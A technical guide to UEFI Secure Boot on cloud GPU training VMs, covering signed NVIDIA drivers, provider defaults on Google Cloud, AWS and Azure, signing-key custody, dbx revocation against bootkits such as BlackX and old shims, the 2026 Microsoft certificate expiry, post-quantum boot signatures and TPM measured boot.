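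On a cloud VM, the boot image can supply the four Secure Boot variables (the platform key, or PK, plus KEK, db and dbx). According to Google Cloud's *Creating custom shielded images*, an image's creator can set all four, and Google fills any gaps with defaults. The default PK belongs to Google. The other defaults come from Microsoft: two KEK certificates, four db certificates and a published dbx list. Permission to create images therefore gives more control than holding the PK, because an image's creator can choose a different PK.

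On most Linux systems, the checks then continue in three steps:

1. The firmware checks shim, the small first bootloader, against dbx and db. Microsoft normally signs shim, which is why Linux starts on machines that trust only Microsoft's certificates.
2. Shim checks the next bootloader or the kernel. It has its own list of accepted certificates, the Machine Owner Key (MOK) list, so that Linux distributions and machine owners can add keys without involving Microsoft.
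3. The kernel checks the signature on each module before loading it. A module is a piece of code, such as a driver, that the kernel can add while it runs.

The third step depends on the guest. As the NSA points out, only some kernels continue to enforce signatures after they have started.

### Why the kernel refuses GPU drivers

Linux distributions sign the modules they build. Red Hat's *Configuring RHEL on AWS with Secure Boot* explains that the company's build system creates a temporary key pair for each kernel build and signs the standard modules with it. Nobody can use that key for other modules afterwards, so a driver from outside the distribution must be signed with a different key, and the matching certificate has to be in db or the MOK list.

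Many NVIDIA driver installations rely on DKMS, which compiles the driver on the machine itself and recompiles it whenever the kernel changes. Google Cloud's *Install GPU drivers* warns that modules built this way don't work under Secure Boot, because by default they lack a proper signature. A routine kernel update can therefore stop a GPU from working.

When NVIDIA software won't install with Secure Boot on, the easiest fix is to turn Secure Boot off, which takes one setting. Some organizations forbid this. In the Google forum thread *Signed NVIDIA drivers for Debian*, an operator at one of them, leesmith, wrote that the team had followed a recommendation to use Debian images, had Secure Boot on as required, and could not install the NVIDIA software at all.

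### Defaults on the three largest clouds

As of December 2026, only Azure turns Secure Boot on for most new VMs.

| Cloud | Secure Boot on a new Linux VM | How an NVIDIA driver can load with Secure Boot on |
|---|---|---|
| Google Compute Engine | Off unless the customer selects it | The customer signs it and builds an image that trusts the certificate, or uses a driver signed by Canonical on Ubuntu |
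| AWS EC2 with Amazon Linux | Off in the standard images | It needs Amazon's signature, or the customer adds a certificate |
| Azure | On for most new generation 2 VMs, the kind that starts with UEFI | On Ubuntu, the customer uses a driver signed by Canonical or adds a key to the MOK list |

Strzelczyk and Eidelman described Google's default in July 2025. Google Cloud's current driver instructions, which already cover Ubuntu 26, still include an option to turn Secure Boot on.

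AWS's *UEFI Secure Boot on AL2027* explains that Amazon Linux 2027 doesn't use shim. The firmware checks the GRUB bootloader directly, and GRUB checks the kernel against the firmware's lists. By default, those lists contain no outside vendor's keys, so once Secure Boot is on, the guest accepts only kernels and modules that Amazon has signed. Customers can turn on Secure Boot by running an enrollment command inside the VM and restarting, or by registering an image that already contains the keys.

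The second method is safer because the enrollment command runs with administrator rights in the guest, and an intruder who already has those rights could interfere with it. AWS also recommends setting such an image's boot mode to "uefi" instead of the usual "uefi-preferred". With "uefi-preferred", a VM that moves to an instance type without UEFI support starts with an older kind of firmware that doesn't enforce Secure Boot.

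Azure's default is Trusted Launch, which combines Secure Boot with a vTPM. Microsoft made it the default for VMs created in the web portal in 2023 (*Trusted launch as default for VMs deployed through the Azure portal*) and extended the default to command-line tools that November. Most large GPU fleets, however, are probably created from templates or with tools such as Terraform. Petri's *Microsoft Makes Trusted Launch the Default for New Azure Gen2 Virtual Machines* reports that the default is now generally available for these too, after a one-time registration of the customer's subscription, but Microsoft's documentation still labels the default for these methods a preview.

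If a VM's size, image or disk doesn't support Trusted Launch, Azure deploys a standard VM instead, according to Petri. Microsoft lists two A100 series, NDasrA100_v4 and NDm_A100_v4, as not currently supported. An operator who relies on Azure's default could therefore get A100 training nodes without Secure Boot and see no error. When a customer moves an existing VM to Trusted Launch, Microsoft turns on the vTPM but leaves Secure Boot off.

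Microsoft's driver instructions weaken the default further. Microsoft tells customers to disable Secure Boot when installing CUDA drivers, which run AI and other computing work, on any Linux system except Ubuntu. GRID drivers, which NVIDIA makes for virtual workstations and shared GPUs, require it off on every Linux system. The GRID instructions on Microsoft's China site also include disabling the vTPM. According to Microsoft, the extension that installs GPU drivers automatically doesn't support Secure Boot either. On Azure's managed Kubernetes service, which runs containers across groups of VMs, Microsoft's *Trusted Launch for Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* says that customers who want Secure Boot on GPU nodes must skip the automatic driver installation. An auditor should check each GPU node instead of relying on the account's default.

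### Google's procedure for a signed driver

Google's method puts the customer's certificate into db when the customer creates the boot image. On an ordinary PC, the owner could add it to the MOK list with the mokutil tool and confirm the change in a menu at the next boot. Google Cloud says this doesn't work on its VMs because the menu can't receive input through the serial console, the text connection used in place of a screen and keyboard.

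The manual procedure in Google Cloud's driver guide has seven steps:

1. Create a private key and a matching certificate with OpenSSL, a common encryption tool.
2. Start a clean VM with Secure Boot off. It needs at least 40 GB of disk space but no GPU, so a cheap machine type is enough.
3. Copy the key and certificate to this build VM and run Google's installer with both files. The installer installs the driver and signs its modules. The VM restarts along the way, and warnings about a missing GPU are normal.
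4. Erase both files with a tool that overwrites them, then shut down the VM.
5. Download Microsoft's four default certificates and check their hashes. Create an image from the build VM's disk, with those four certificates and the new one as its db.
6. Start a GPU VM from the image with Secure Boot, the vTPM and integrity monitoring turned on.
7. Run "mokutil --sb-state" to check that Secure Boot is on, and "nvidia-smi" to check that the driver can communicate with the GPU.

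The build VM runs without Secure Boot because its firmware doesn't trust the new certificate yet. If malicious code gets into the driver files before step 3, it will receive a genuine signature, and every GPU VM made from the image will accept it. A build VM should therefore start from an official image, be used for nothing else and exist only briefly.

Step 5 is the easiest to get wrong. The certificates a customer supplies for db replace the defaults instead of adding to them. If the customer supplies only the driver certificate, the firmware no longer trusts the Microsoft signature on shim, and the VM won't start. The list contains two generations of Microsoft certificates because those from 2011 began to expire in June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Secure Boot certificate updates for Linux on Azure virtual machines* (2026).

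Step 6 is also necessary because an image that trusts the right certificate doesn't turn on Secure Boot by itself. Someone must select the option for each VM or set it in the template used to create the VMs.

Google also offers a script that automates the build, which takes up to 20 minutes according to Google's documentation. Strzelczyk and Eidelman allow up to 30 minutes. Neither the script nor the manual method works for the virtual workstation versions of Google's GPUs. On Windows VMs, Google's normal driver installer already works with Secure Boot.

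Customers can also turn on Secure Boot for an existing VM by stopping it, changing the setting and restarting it. This works only if the VM already has a driver signed with a key that it trusts. For a fleet of training nodes, replacing the VMs with new ones from the signed image is usually simpler. Replacement is also usually simpler for kernel updates, since the driver's modules have to match the kernel. An operator can build and test a new image for each update, and keep the old one until the new one passes both commands in step 7.

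### Drivers signed by Canonical

Ubuntu users may not need to sign modules themselves, because Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, distributes signed NVIDIA modules. Google Cloud gives instructions for Ubuntu 18.04, 20.04 and 22.04, and Microsoft's *Install NVIDIA GPU drivers on N-series VMs running Linux* confirms that Canonical's drivers work with Secure Boot on Azure. A third-party driver on Azure's Ubuntu VMs needs a new Machine Owner Key.

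Customers who use Canonical's drivers have no private key to protect and don't need a special image, so these drivers are the better choice wherever a suitable version exists. Google suggests removing DKMS afterwards so that nobody accidentally installs an unsigned module.

The drawback is that Canonical decides which driver versions are available. In the Microsoft forum thread *Cannot install gpu driver 535, A100 80G gpus*, a customer needed version 535 but could get only version 470 through Ubuntu's installation tool. The customer then tried NVIDIA's own installer, which warned that the kernel might not load the module and offered to sign it. Google Cloud recommends driver branch 580 for nearly all its current GPUs, including the H100 and B200, so operators should check that Canonical offers a signed version of that branch before choosing this method.

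### Whose certificates to trust

Microsoft's certificates allow a VM to start mainstream Linux systems without extra work. Because Microsoft signs boot programs for many vendors, they also allow the VM to start many programs that a training node never needs. An attacker could use any of these programs to bypass Secure Boot if it has a known flaw and is not in dbx.

An operator can instead trust only its own certificates. The firmware then rejects boot programs signed by anyone else, but the operator has to sign every bootloader and kernel, including urgent security updates. If the operator also replaces the PK and KEK, it has to sign its own changes to db and dbx. A mistake in any of these steps can stop the whole fleet from starting, so this choice suits organizations that already build their own operating system images.

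A less drastic option for a Linux training node on Google Cloud is to leave the two Windows certificates out of its db and keep the two that cover shim. The NSA says that some Linux systems remove Microsoft's certificate for Windows, but that removing the separate certificate for shim is unusual. Red Hat's *Configuring RHEL on Google Cloud with Secure Boot* shows another option, with Red Hat's certificate as the PK, certificates from Red Hat and Microsoft as KEKs, and a custom certificate in db.

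For most operators, Microsoft's certificates plus one for the GPU driver are a reasonable starting point. Amazon Linux gives AWS customers a narrower list of certificates without requiring them to sign kernels themselves, but they then depend on Amazon for every kernel update.

### Where the signing key lives and who may use it

The certificate in Google's procedure is for a driver, but the firmware also accepts bootloaders and kernels signed with the key for any certificate in db. Someone who steals the driver's signing key and gains administrator rights in a training VM can therefore sign and install a bootkit that Secure Boot will accept.

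The sample command in Google Cloud's guide creates a private key without a password and a certificate that lasts 100 years. These settings are convenient for a demonstration but a poor choice for a key that many machines trust. In the same guide, Google advises against keeping the key unencrypted on a disk and suggests Secret Manager, its storage service for passwords and keys. For AWS, Red Hat gives the stricter advice to generate and store private keys away from the instance that uses them.

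Google's procedure departs from that advice for a short time, because it copies the key to the build VM. Erasing the file protects the finished image, but not a disk snapshot that someone took earlier. Operators have two main ways to reduce the risk:

- They can create a new key for each image and destroy it after signing, much as Red Hat does for its kernels. A thief then has only a few minutes to steal it. However, VMs from older images won't accept a driver signed with the next key, so the operator has to replace them to update the driver.
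- They can keep one key in a separate signing service that receives driver files and returns signatures. Existing VMs can then accept new drivers, but the operator has to protect the service for years and adapt Google's installer, which expects the key as a file.

The first option suits training clusters that operators already rebuild from images. It also limits the damage if a signing key is stolen. With Google's default settings, the customer does not hold the private keys for the PK or KEK, and so cannot sign an update that removes the stolen key's certificate from a VM's db. The practical response is to build a new image and replace every VM that trusts the stolen key.

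Anyone who can read the private key can sign code for every VM that trusts it. People who run training jobs don't need this access. An automated build process can hold the key instead, with a second person reviewing changes to the build script and the driver version.

The power to switch Secure Boot off needs similar limits, and there are several ways to do it:

- On Compute Engine, permission to edit a VM's settings is enough. Google Cloud logs the change as an event named "updateShieldedInstanceConfig".
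- On Azure, the switch is in the VM's configuration, according to Microsoft's *Trusted Launch FAQ*. A person who deploys a new VM can also choose the security type "Standard", which leaves out Trusted Launch entirely.
- On AWS, a person who copies an image and changes its stored UEFI data can disable Secure Boot for VMs started from the copy, as AWS warns.

Logs of changed settings would miss a VM created without Secure Boot, or one that has Secure Boot on but uses an image with an extra certificate. An auditor should therefore list the Secure Boot state of every running GPU VM and compare the certificates in each image with an approved list. Google's command for describing an image shows the certificates attached to it. Azure's security service, Defender for Cloud, reports VMs with Secure Boot off but rates the finding as low severity, so a busy team could overlook it.

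### How failure shows

If the firmware rejects the bootloader, the VM doesn't start. On Google Cloud, the "Security Violation" entry in the serial console log includes the boot option that failed. The most likely cause on a newly built image is a signature database (db) without Microsoft's certificates. If the VM started normally before, the operator should treat the message as a sign of a possible attack and save a copy of the disk before repairing anything.

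A rejected driver is harder to recognize, because the VM starts and accepts logins as usual. Faiz (2026) posted a typical case from an Azure VM with an NVIDIA A10. The system listed the GPU among its devices, but nvidia-smi reported that it couldn't communicate with the driver. This looks like an ordinary installation fault, but reinstalling the same unsigned driver won't fix it. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that GRID drivers require Secure Boot to be off.

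Before following such advice, an operator can check the kernel log for a rejected module and see which key, if any, signed the driver. On Azure, Defender for Cloud can also raise a low-severity alert when the kernel refuses a module. Microsoft advises investigating these alerts even though the module never ran. The module may be a GPU driver that somebody forgot to sign, or an intruder's.

If Secure Boot is off, an unsigned driver loads without an error, nvidia-smi works and training proceeds. The NSA warns administrators that having a TPM or an encrypted disk does not mean Secure Boot is on, since both work without it. Even when mokutil reports that Secure Boot is on, the kernel may not be checking module signatures. An operator can test this by trying to load a harmless unsigned module on a spare VM from the same image. If the module loads, the VM is not enforcing driver signatures.

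## Keeping Secure Boot effective: revocation, bypasses and key replacement

A VM that rejects every unsigned boot file can still start a signed program with a known security flaw. The signature remains valid after the flaw is discovered, so an attacker can reinstall the old version and exploit the flaw to run unsigned code.

Installing a corrected bootloader replaces the copy on one disk, but every other copy of the old version still has a valid signature. Blocking the old version requires adding its hash or its signer's certificate to dbx, the firmware's list of forbidden files and signers. AWS's *How UEFI Secure Boot works with Amazon EC2 instances* (2026) says that the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the UEFI standard, publishes a dbx of known bad files and certificates. Each machine stores its own copy, which covers only the flaws known when that copy was last updated.

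A hash in dbx blocks only one file, so blocking a hundred flawed builds of a bootloader takes a hundred entries, while a certificate in dbx blocks everything its owner signed with it, including good files that some machines need to start. Linux developers therefore added SBAT, a version-based method in which shim refuses any component older than a stated minimum.

Windows normally installs revocations with its monthly updates, and Linux users can get them from the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, an online source of firmware updates. On Amazon Linux 2027, AWS delivers them with updates to the bootloader and kernel packages. After such an update, older versions of these packages may no longer boot, so an operator who keeps an old kernel as a fallback should retest it.

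### BlackX: patched machines without the revocation

The Windows bootloader flaw known as Baton Drop dates from 2022, and attackers were still using it in 2026. The flaw remained exploitable after Microsoft patched it because the patches corrected the bootloader but didn't use dbx to revoke trust in the unpatched versions, as NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) explained. By then, criminals were selling BlackLotus, a bootkit that exploits the flaw. WeLiveSecurity (2023), the security company ESET's research site, reported that it sold for $5,000 on hacking forums.

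*New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (Securelist, 2026), by the security company Kaspersky, describes a similar bootkit that uses the same flaw. The attackers targeted diplomatic organizations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan in early 2026, according to *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (The Hacker News, 2026). Kaspersky suspects APT41, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state.

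The attackers first got administrator rights on their victims' machines, though Kaspersky has not identified how. They then used BlackX to stay hidden and keep their access. Microsoft had said that BlackLotus, too, can be installed only after intruders gain privileged or physical access.

Baton Drop worked on patched machines because their owners had not taken the manual steps that activate the revocation. Those steps include adding an old Microsoft certificate, Windows Production PCA 2011, to dbx. Kaspersky thinks the attackers expected few organizations to have done this. The step is easy to postpone because it also blocks good Windows bootloaders signed with the old certificate, including those on recovery disks and in backups. The machine needs a bootloader signed with a newer certificate before the old certificate is added to dbx.

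Like BlackLotus, BlackX adds its own keys to the Machine Owner Key (MOK) list, so an auditor should treat an unexplained entry there as a warning sign.

### Eleven forgotten shims

BlackX depends on an old Windows bootloader, but old Linux bootloaders cause the same problem. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) describes eleven copies of shim, all version 0.9 or earlier, that still had valid Microsoft signatures. They came with Linux distributions, PC diagnostic tools and other utilities. An attacker can bring one of these shims to any machine that trusts Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party boot programs, whatever its operating system and whether or not any of these products is installed.

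CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, compares this to attacks in which intruders install a genuine but flawed driver. The intruder has to put the shim on the boot disk and make the machine start from it, which normally takes administrator rights or physical access.

Much of the danger comes from the second-stage bootloaders that these shims trust. Most are versions of GRUB 2, and many have known vulnerabilities. *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that ESET demonstrated the problem with a shim from Oracle Linux and a GRUB 2 flaw from 2015. The attack required no memory corruption or reverse engineering, so attackers with modest skills could carry it out.

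Shim has enforced its own list of forbidden keys and files only since version 0.9, and SBAT only since version 15.3, so an attacker can avoid both checks by starting a shim that predates them. The firmware's dbx is therefore the only list that reliably blocks these old shims.

ESET reported the shims in February 2026, and Microsoft added them to its dbx update on June 9. Any machine that trusts the 2011 certificate and has an older dbx will still accept them. More such shims probably exist, because public records of shims submitted for signing begin only in 2017.

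ESET chose not to publish these files as indicators of compromise because they belong to legitimate software on thousands of machines that nobody has attacked. Finding one on an office computer is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Finding one on a training node built from a current image would be much more suspicious, and measured boot could also reveal it there because its hash would differ from the expected one.

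### A command shell inside the firmware

CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass* (2026), also known as VU#718077, describes a flaw that updating dbx doesn't fix. The UEFI Shell is a command-line program that technicians use to diagnose a machine before its operating system starts. It can read and change physical memory, including the values that Secure Boot relies on. Many manufacturers store it in the firmware's flash chip and hide its boot entry while Secure Boot is on. Stas Lyakhov, a researcher at Eclypsium, found that an attacker who can change boot entries could still reach it.

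The shell is part of the firmware, so the usual signature check may not apply to it. Insyde, a firmware maker, says that code in some areas of its firmware may run unsigned under Secure Boot. The fix is a firmware update from the manufacturer. CERT/CC also recommends that organizations monitor changes to boot entries.

AMI, which supplies firmware to many server makers, and GIGABYTE, which sells GPU servers, confirmed that the flaw affects their products. GIGABYTE said an attacker needs root privileges and that the company planned to release a corrected BIOS by July 14, 2026. Insyde expects the flaw to affect only some of its customers, because most leave the shell out of that area. Cisco reported a variation of the flaw in its UCS servers and published a separate advisory.

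Another CERT/CC note covers copies of the shell that computer makers signed with their own certificates. These copies work only on machines whose db list of trusted signers includes the maker's certificate, and an attacker also needs administrator rights or physical access.

### Which flaws reach cloud VMs and GPU servers

Cloud VMs and physical GPU servers can both be vulnerable to flawed bootloaders, because both use db and dbx. The flaws in the firmware itself depend on who built it.

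| Flaw | Access needed | Fix | Cloud VM | Bare-metal GPU server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Windows bootloaders with Baton Drop | Administrator rights or physical access | Revocation in dbx | At risk if db trusts the old Windows certificate and dbx lacks the revocation | Same conditions |
| Eleven old shims | Administrator rights or physical access | The dbx update of June 9, 2026 | At risk if db trusts Microsoft's 2011 third-party certificate and dbx is older | Same conditions |
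| Shell stored in the firmware | Ability to change boot entries | Firmware update | Depends on the provider's firmware | At risk on affected models until updated |
| Shell signed by a computer maker | Administrator rights or physical access | Revocation of the signed shell | Not at risk with only Microsoft's default certificates | At risk if the server trusts that maker's certificate |

A VM's age matters for the first two rows. Google Cloud says that a VM keeps its certificates in its own firmware variables and that restarting it doesn't refresh them. The dbx is another of these variables, so a VM created before June 9, 2026 probably still accepts the eleven shims unless its guest has installed the update. Long-running training nodes and old serving VMs therefore need checking first.

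Operators can also reduce the number of old boot files their machines accept by trusting fewer certificates. A Linux node whose db leaves out the Windows certificates rejects the Windows bootloaders that have the Baton Drop vulnerability. Amazon Linux 2027 with Amazon's default keys rejects both the old Windows bootloaders and the eleven shims, because it trusts no Microsoft certificate. AWS advises anyone building an Amazon Linux image with Secure Boot already on to use the file of keys and revocations from the same release. Otherwise, the image may start with an outdated dbx.

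Customers have little public information about the shell stored in firmware. CERT/CC notified Amazon, Google and Microsoft on April 8, 2026. Five months later, its note listed all three as "Unknown" and contained no statement from any of them. The same was true of Dell, Supermicro, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo. An "Unknown" status doesn't mean that a company's products have the flaw. But Insyde traces the flaw to EDK II, an open-source project on which much UEFI firmware is based, so customers have good reason to ask whether their provider's VM firmware contains the shell.

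On a rented bare-metal server, the customer has root privileges from the start and so meets GIGABYTE's condition for the attack. A hostile customer might use the flaw to tamper with the server's boot, so the provider has to make sure no tampering persists for the next customer. Where customers can't write to the firmware, as on AWS, the provider also has to install the firmware update.

### Why the 2026 expiry blocks nothing

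Many operators learned about Secure Boot certificates in 2026 because Microsoft's 2011 certificates were about to expire. Google Cloud lists these dates:

| Purpose | Old certificate and expiry | Replacement and expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize changes to db and dbx | Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011, June 24, 2026 | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023, March 2038 |
| Sign shim and other third-party bootloaders | Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA 2011, June 27, 2026 | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023, June 2038 |
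| Sign the Windows bootloader | Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011, October 19, 2026 | Windows UEFI CA 2023, June 2035 |

AlmaLinux's *UEFI Secure Boot* states that Secure Boot doesn't check expiry dates when a machine starts. CIQ's *No, your Secure Boot certificate is not expiring in June* explains that firmware has no reliable way to verify the clock at that point. Old files with valid signatures, including flawed ones, therefore still pass. Writing about BlackX, Kaspersky's researchers noted that the old Windows certificate had expired but the vulnerable bootloader would still load unless the owner had added the certificate to dbx. Broadcom's *Secure Boot Certificate Expirations* likewise treats expiry and revocation as independent decisions.

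Expiry does affect new files. Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* explains that nobody can sign new shims with the 2011 key after June 2026. A machine that trusts only the 2011 certificate will reject a shim signed only with the 2023 key.

Google Cloud expects no immediate boot failures, because operating system makers plan to sign their updates with both keys "for the foreseeable future". This is hard to reconcile with Red Hat's account, in which the next new shim may have only the 2023 signature. Shims that already have both signatures, such as AlmaLinux's current one, will continue to work. But the next new shim could be an urgent security fix, so operators shouldn't rely on a long period of dual signing.

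The old key exchange key (KEK) poses a less visible problem. Firmware accepts changes to dbx only from a signer it trusts, and Microsoft is moving that role to the 2023 KEK. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a machine without the new certificates still starts and operates normally. Microsoft (2026) adds that a Windows VM on Azure without them no longer receives new revocations or fixes for boot-level flaws. The owner would see no error, but the VM would remain vulnerable to any flawed bootloader found later.

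### Which VMs need new certificates

On Google Compute Engine, the expiry affects only VMs that have Secure Boot on and were created before November 7, 2025. Secure Boot is off by default there, so many GPU VMs need no new certificates, but they also lack its protection. Google's Container-Optimized OS, which some managed services use, needs no action.

GPU images can be an exception to the date rule. An image made for signed drivers has a custom db in place of Google's defaults. If that db contains only the 2011 Microsoft certificates and a driver certificate, a VM created from the image today still won't trust the 2023 certificates. Operators should check the image as well as the VM's creation date.

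On Azure, Windows VMs created before March 2024 lack the new certificates in their firmware, while later ones typically have them. Windows usually installs the certificates through monthly updates, but some VMs need an administrator to start the process.

On AWS, the builder of a custom image chooses its certificates. AWS warns that the KEK in its example dates from September 2021 and that builders must use Microsoft's latest one. An image built from that example can't contain the 2023 KEK.

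Physical servers normally get their new KEK from the hardware manufacturer, so Red Hat identifies old servers without firmware updates as a problem. GPU servers also have add-in cards with option ROMs, small drivers that the host's firmware runs from the card. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that the 2023 certificates include a separate one for option ROMs. A host that needs signed card drivers but no third-party bootloader can therefore trust those drivers without also trusting third-party bootloaders.

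### An update order that keeps machines bootable

The machine must trust a new bootloader before someone installs it, and the new bootloader must work before dbx blocks the old one. For a Linux training or serving VM, this gives the following order:

1. List the VMs that have Secure Boot on, with their creation dates and any custom certificates in their images.
2. Save model checkpoints, back up important data and confirm that someone can get at the disk recovery keys. If secrets are sealed to PCR 7, the register that covers Secure Boot's settings, unseal them or back them up.
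3. Try the remaining steps on a spare VM from the same image.
4. Add the 2023 certificates to db and KEK.
5. Restart the VM and use mokutil to check that both lists contain them.
6. Install the new shim, bootloader and kernel. Restart, and check that the GPU driver loads.
7. Install the latest dbx and restart again.
8. Seal the secrets to the new PCR 7 value.
9. Update the images, templates and backups from which the organization creates or restores VMs.

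The second step matters because every change to the Secure Boot variables changes PCR 7. At the next start, a disk whose key depends on the old value won't unlock automatically. Google warns that customers can lose sealed secrets permanently if they have no other copy.

On a VM with a custom platform key (PK), step 4 may update db but fail to update the KEK. Google Cloud's *Update KEK and db certificates* explains that the existing Microsoft KEK authorizes the db update, while the VM's PK must authorize the new KEK. Google has signed the KEK update for VMs that use its default PK. A VM with only the db update can start new shims but may reject future revocations, so step 5 checks both lists. Customers with custom keys have to sign the updates themselves or replace the VM.

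CIQ, a company that supports Rocky Linux, advises against manual certificate changes because a mistake can make a machine unusable. This is a good reason to follow the provider's tested procedure, but a machine that never replaced its old KEK would not get new revocations.

Administrators of image-based fleets can unknowingly deploy a new bootloader before the VMs' firmware trusts it. Citrix's *VDA Boot Failure (“No Boot Media”) After MCS Catalog Update* describes virtual desktops that failed to boot because an administrator had put the new bootloader into a master image while the VMs' firmware still trusted only the 2011 certificate. Microsoft warns of the same mismatch when customers redeploy a new image onto Azure VMs created before March 2024. Azure's images contain the Windows bootloader but no firmware certificates, so updating the image doesn't update an existing VM's certificates.

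Restoring a backup can also undo a certificate update. On Google Cloud, a machine image includes the VM's firmware variables, so restoring one from before November 2025 brings back the old certificates, and the VM may not start if its disk has a newer bootloader. A disk snapshot contains no firmware variables, so a VM created from one gets Google's current certificates.

Google recommends replacing old VMs rather than updating their certificates in place. Operators of GPU fleets can replace theirs at convenient checkpoints, once a test node built from the new image has started correctly.

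If an operator temporarily turns Secure Boot off to repair a VM that won't start, the VM accepts any bootloader until Secure Boot is back on. An attacker could have caused the startup error, so the operator should keep the VM away from production data while Secure Boot is off and record who turned it off.

### Signature algorithms and keys fixed in hardware

Replacing certificates doesn't help if their signature algorithm can be broken. Microsoft's 2023 certificates still use RSA, as the 2011 ones did, and an attacker who could forge RSA signatures could sign a new bootkit that isn't in any dbx. Quantum computers are the best-known long-term threat. D'Onghia and Lioy explain that a large enough one could break today's public-key signatures but would only weaken hash functions. They therefore recommend longer hashes such as SHA-384 or SHA-512 for measured boot, but Secure Boot needs a different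 signature algorithm.

They prefer hash-based signatures for boot code. The simplest kind works as follows:

1. The signer creates two secret random numbers for each bit of a file's hash and publishes the hashes of all these numbers as the public key.
2. To sign the file, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1.
3. The verifier hashes the revealed numbers and compares the results with the public key.

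To sign a different file, a forger would need numbers that the signer hasn't revealed, and finding them would mean reversing the hash function. The signer can use each key safely only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the numbers.

Two established schemes, LMS and XMSS, use a more compact version of this idea and combine many one-time keys in a tree of hashes. The top of the tree serves as a single public key of 32 to 64 bytes. The signer must record which one-time keys it has used, and there is a real danger of reusing one if, for example, someone restores a signing server from an old backup. Only the firmware maker has to keep this record, not the server that checks the signature.

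| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Main drawback for boot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS and XMSS | 32–64 bytes | 2.5–12 kB | The signer must never reuse a one-time key |
| SLH-DSA (hash-based) | 32–64 bytes | 7.9–49.9 kB | Large signatures and slow signing |
| ML-DSA (lattice-based) | 1.3–2.6 kB | 2.4–4.6 kB | Newer mathematics that researchers have studied less |

The hash-based schemes have small public keys, which helps a security chip that may have to store its first key in read-only memory or fuses. Larger signatures matter less for a kernel file of many megabytes.

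D'Onghia and Lioy argue that the change should start as early as possible in the boot sequence. If a chip's boot ROM accepts only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker who can forge them can replace the firmware that performs all later checks. A post-quantum signature on the kernel would then offer little protection. Titan's versioned keys wouldn't help either, since a forger could sign malicious firmware with a high version number and obtain the keys for that version.

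Firmware makers can replace a public key stored in updatable firmware if they planned for it. A key or algorithm in a boot ROM is permanent, unless the chip already contains an alternative that the owner can activate. VMs are easier to change because their firmware is software that the provider can update.

This question became more pressing on December 5, 2026, when the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* appeared. While testing unreleased AI models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards.

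The statement doesn't show that anyone can forge a Secure Boot signature. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which Microsoft's boot certificates use. Some security chips use elliptic-curve signatures instead, and it isn't clear from public information whether the weaknesses affect those. Operators therefore have no reason to turn off Secure Boot or rush untested keys onto their machines.

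The statement does weaken the assumption that today's signatures will remain safe until someone builds a large quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved up their switch to post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027. An organization that buys GPU servers now may still run them years after that date. Before ordering, it should ask which signature algorithms the boot ROM accepts, whether the owner can activate a post-quantum algorithm after delivery, and who holds the key that authorizes the change.

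## How measured boot records what was loaded

Measured boot can reveal an old, flawed bootloader that Secure Boot still accepts. The measured boot record consists of a set of TPM registers that software cannot rewrite and an ordinary log of how the registers got their values.

### The extend rule

A typical TPM has 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot put a value of its choice into the ones that cover the boot. It can only send the TPM a measurement, and the TPM combines this with the register's current value:

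new PCR = H(old PCR ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. This operation is called "extend". At each restart, the register returns to a fixed value, normally all zeros.

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) tells firmware makers how to use the registers on a PC, and cloud VMs follow it with some changes. Its central rule is that each program in the boot chain must measure the next one before handing over control. The group still lists the 2023 version as the latest.

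Because of that order, malicious code cannot erase its own entry. When a bootloader executes its first instruction, the TPM has already added the bootloader's hash to the register. The bootloader can send further measurements, but the TPM hashes each one together with the register's current value, which depends on the bootloader. To restore the value of a clean boot, the bootloader would need a measurement that produces exactly that value when hashed with the current one. Restarting the machine doesn't help, because the firmware then measures the bootloader again. The remaining option is to reset the TPM alone while the machine keeps running, as in the reset-line attack described earlier.

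Nothing checks the first measuring program in this way, so a malicious one could send the TPM false hashes and leave every register looking normal. The specification calls this program implicitly trusted and allows only the manufacturer to provide ways to change it. If the first program cannot start the TPM, a later program might start it and enter false measurements, so the specification requires the first program to either make the TPM unreachable or restart or disable the machine. If the first program cannot measure the firmware, it must add an error value to PCRs 0 to 7.

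On a rented VM, the provider's VM firmware takes the first measurement, so the customer has to trust that firmware as well as the vTPM.

### A toy example

The extend rule is easier to follow with a hash function small enough to work out by hand:

H(p, m) = (7p + m) mod 97

Here p is the register's current value, m is the measurement, and "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. This function is not secure. Suppose the register starts at 0 and the firmware, bootloader and kernel have measurements 12, 30 and 45. The first step gives 7 × 0 + 12 = 12. The second gives 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, which leaves 17. The third gives 7 × 17 + 45 = 164, which leaves 67.

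| Boot | Measurements | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12, 30, 45 | 12, 17, 67 |
| First two swapped | 30, 12, 45 | 30, 28, 47 |
| Bootloader altered | 12, 31, 45 | 12, 18, 74 |

A register's final value depends on what the machine loaded and in which order. Firmware makers therefore have to keep the order the same across boots. Otherwise, a secret sealed to that value would stay locked after a harmless restart.

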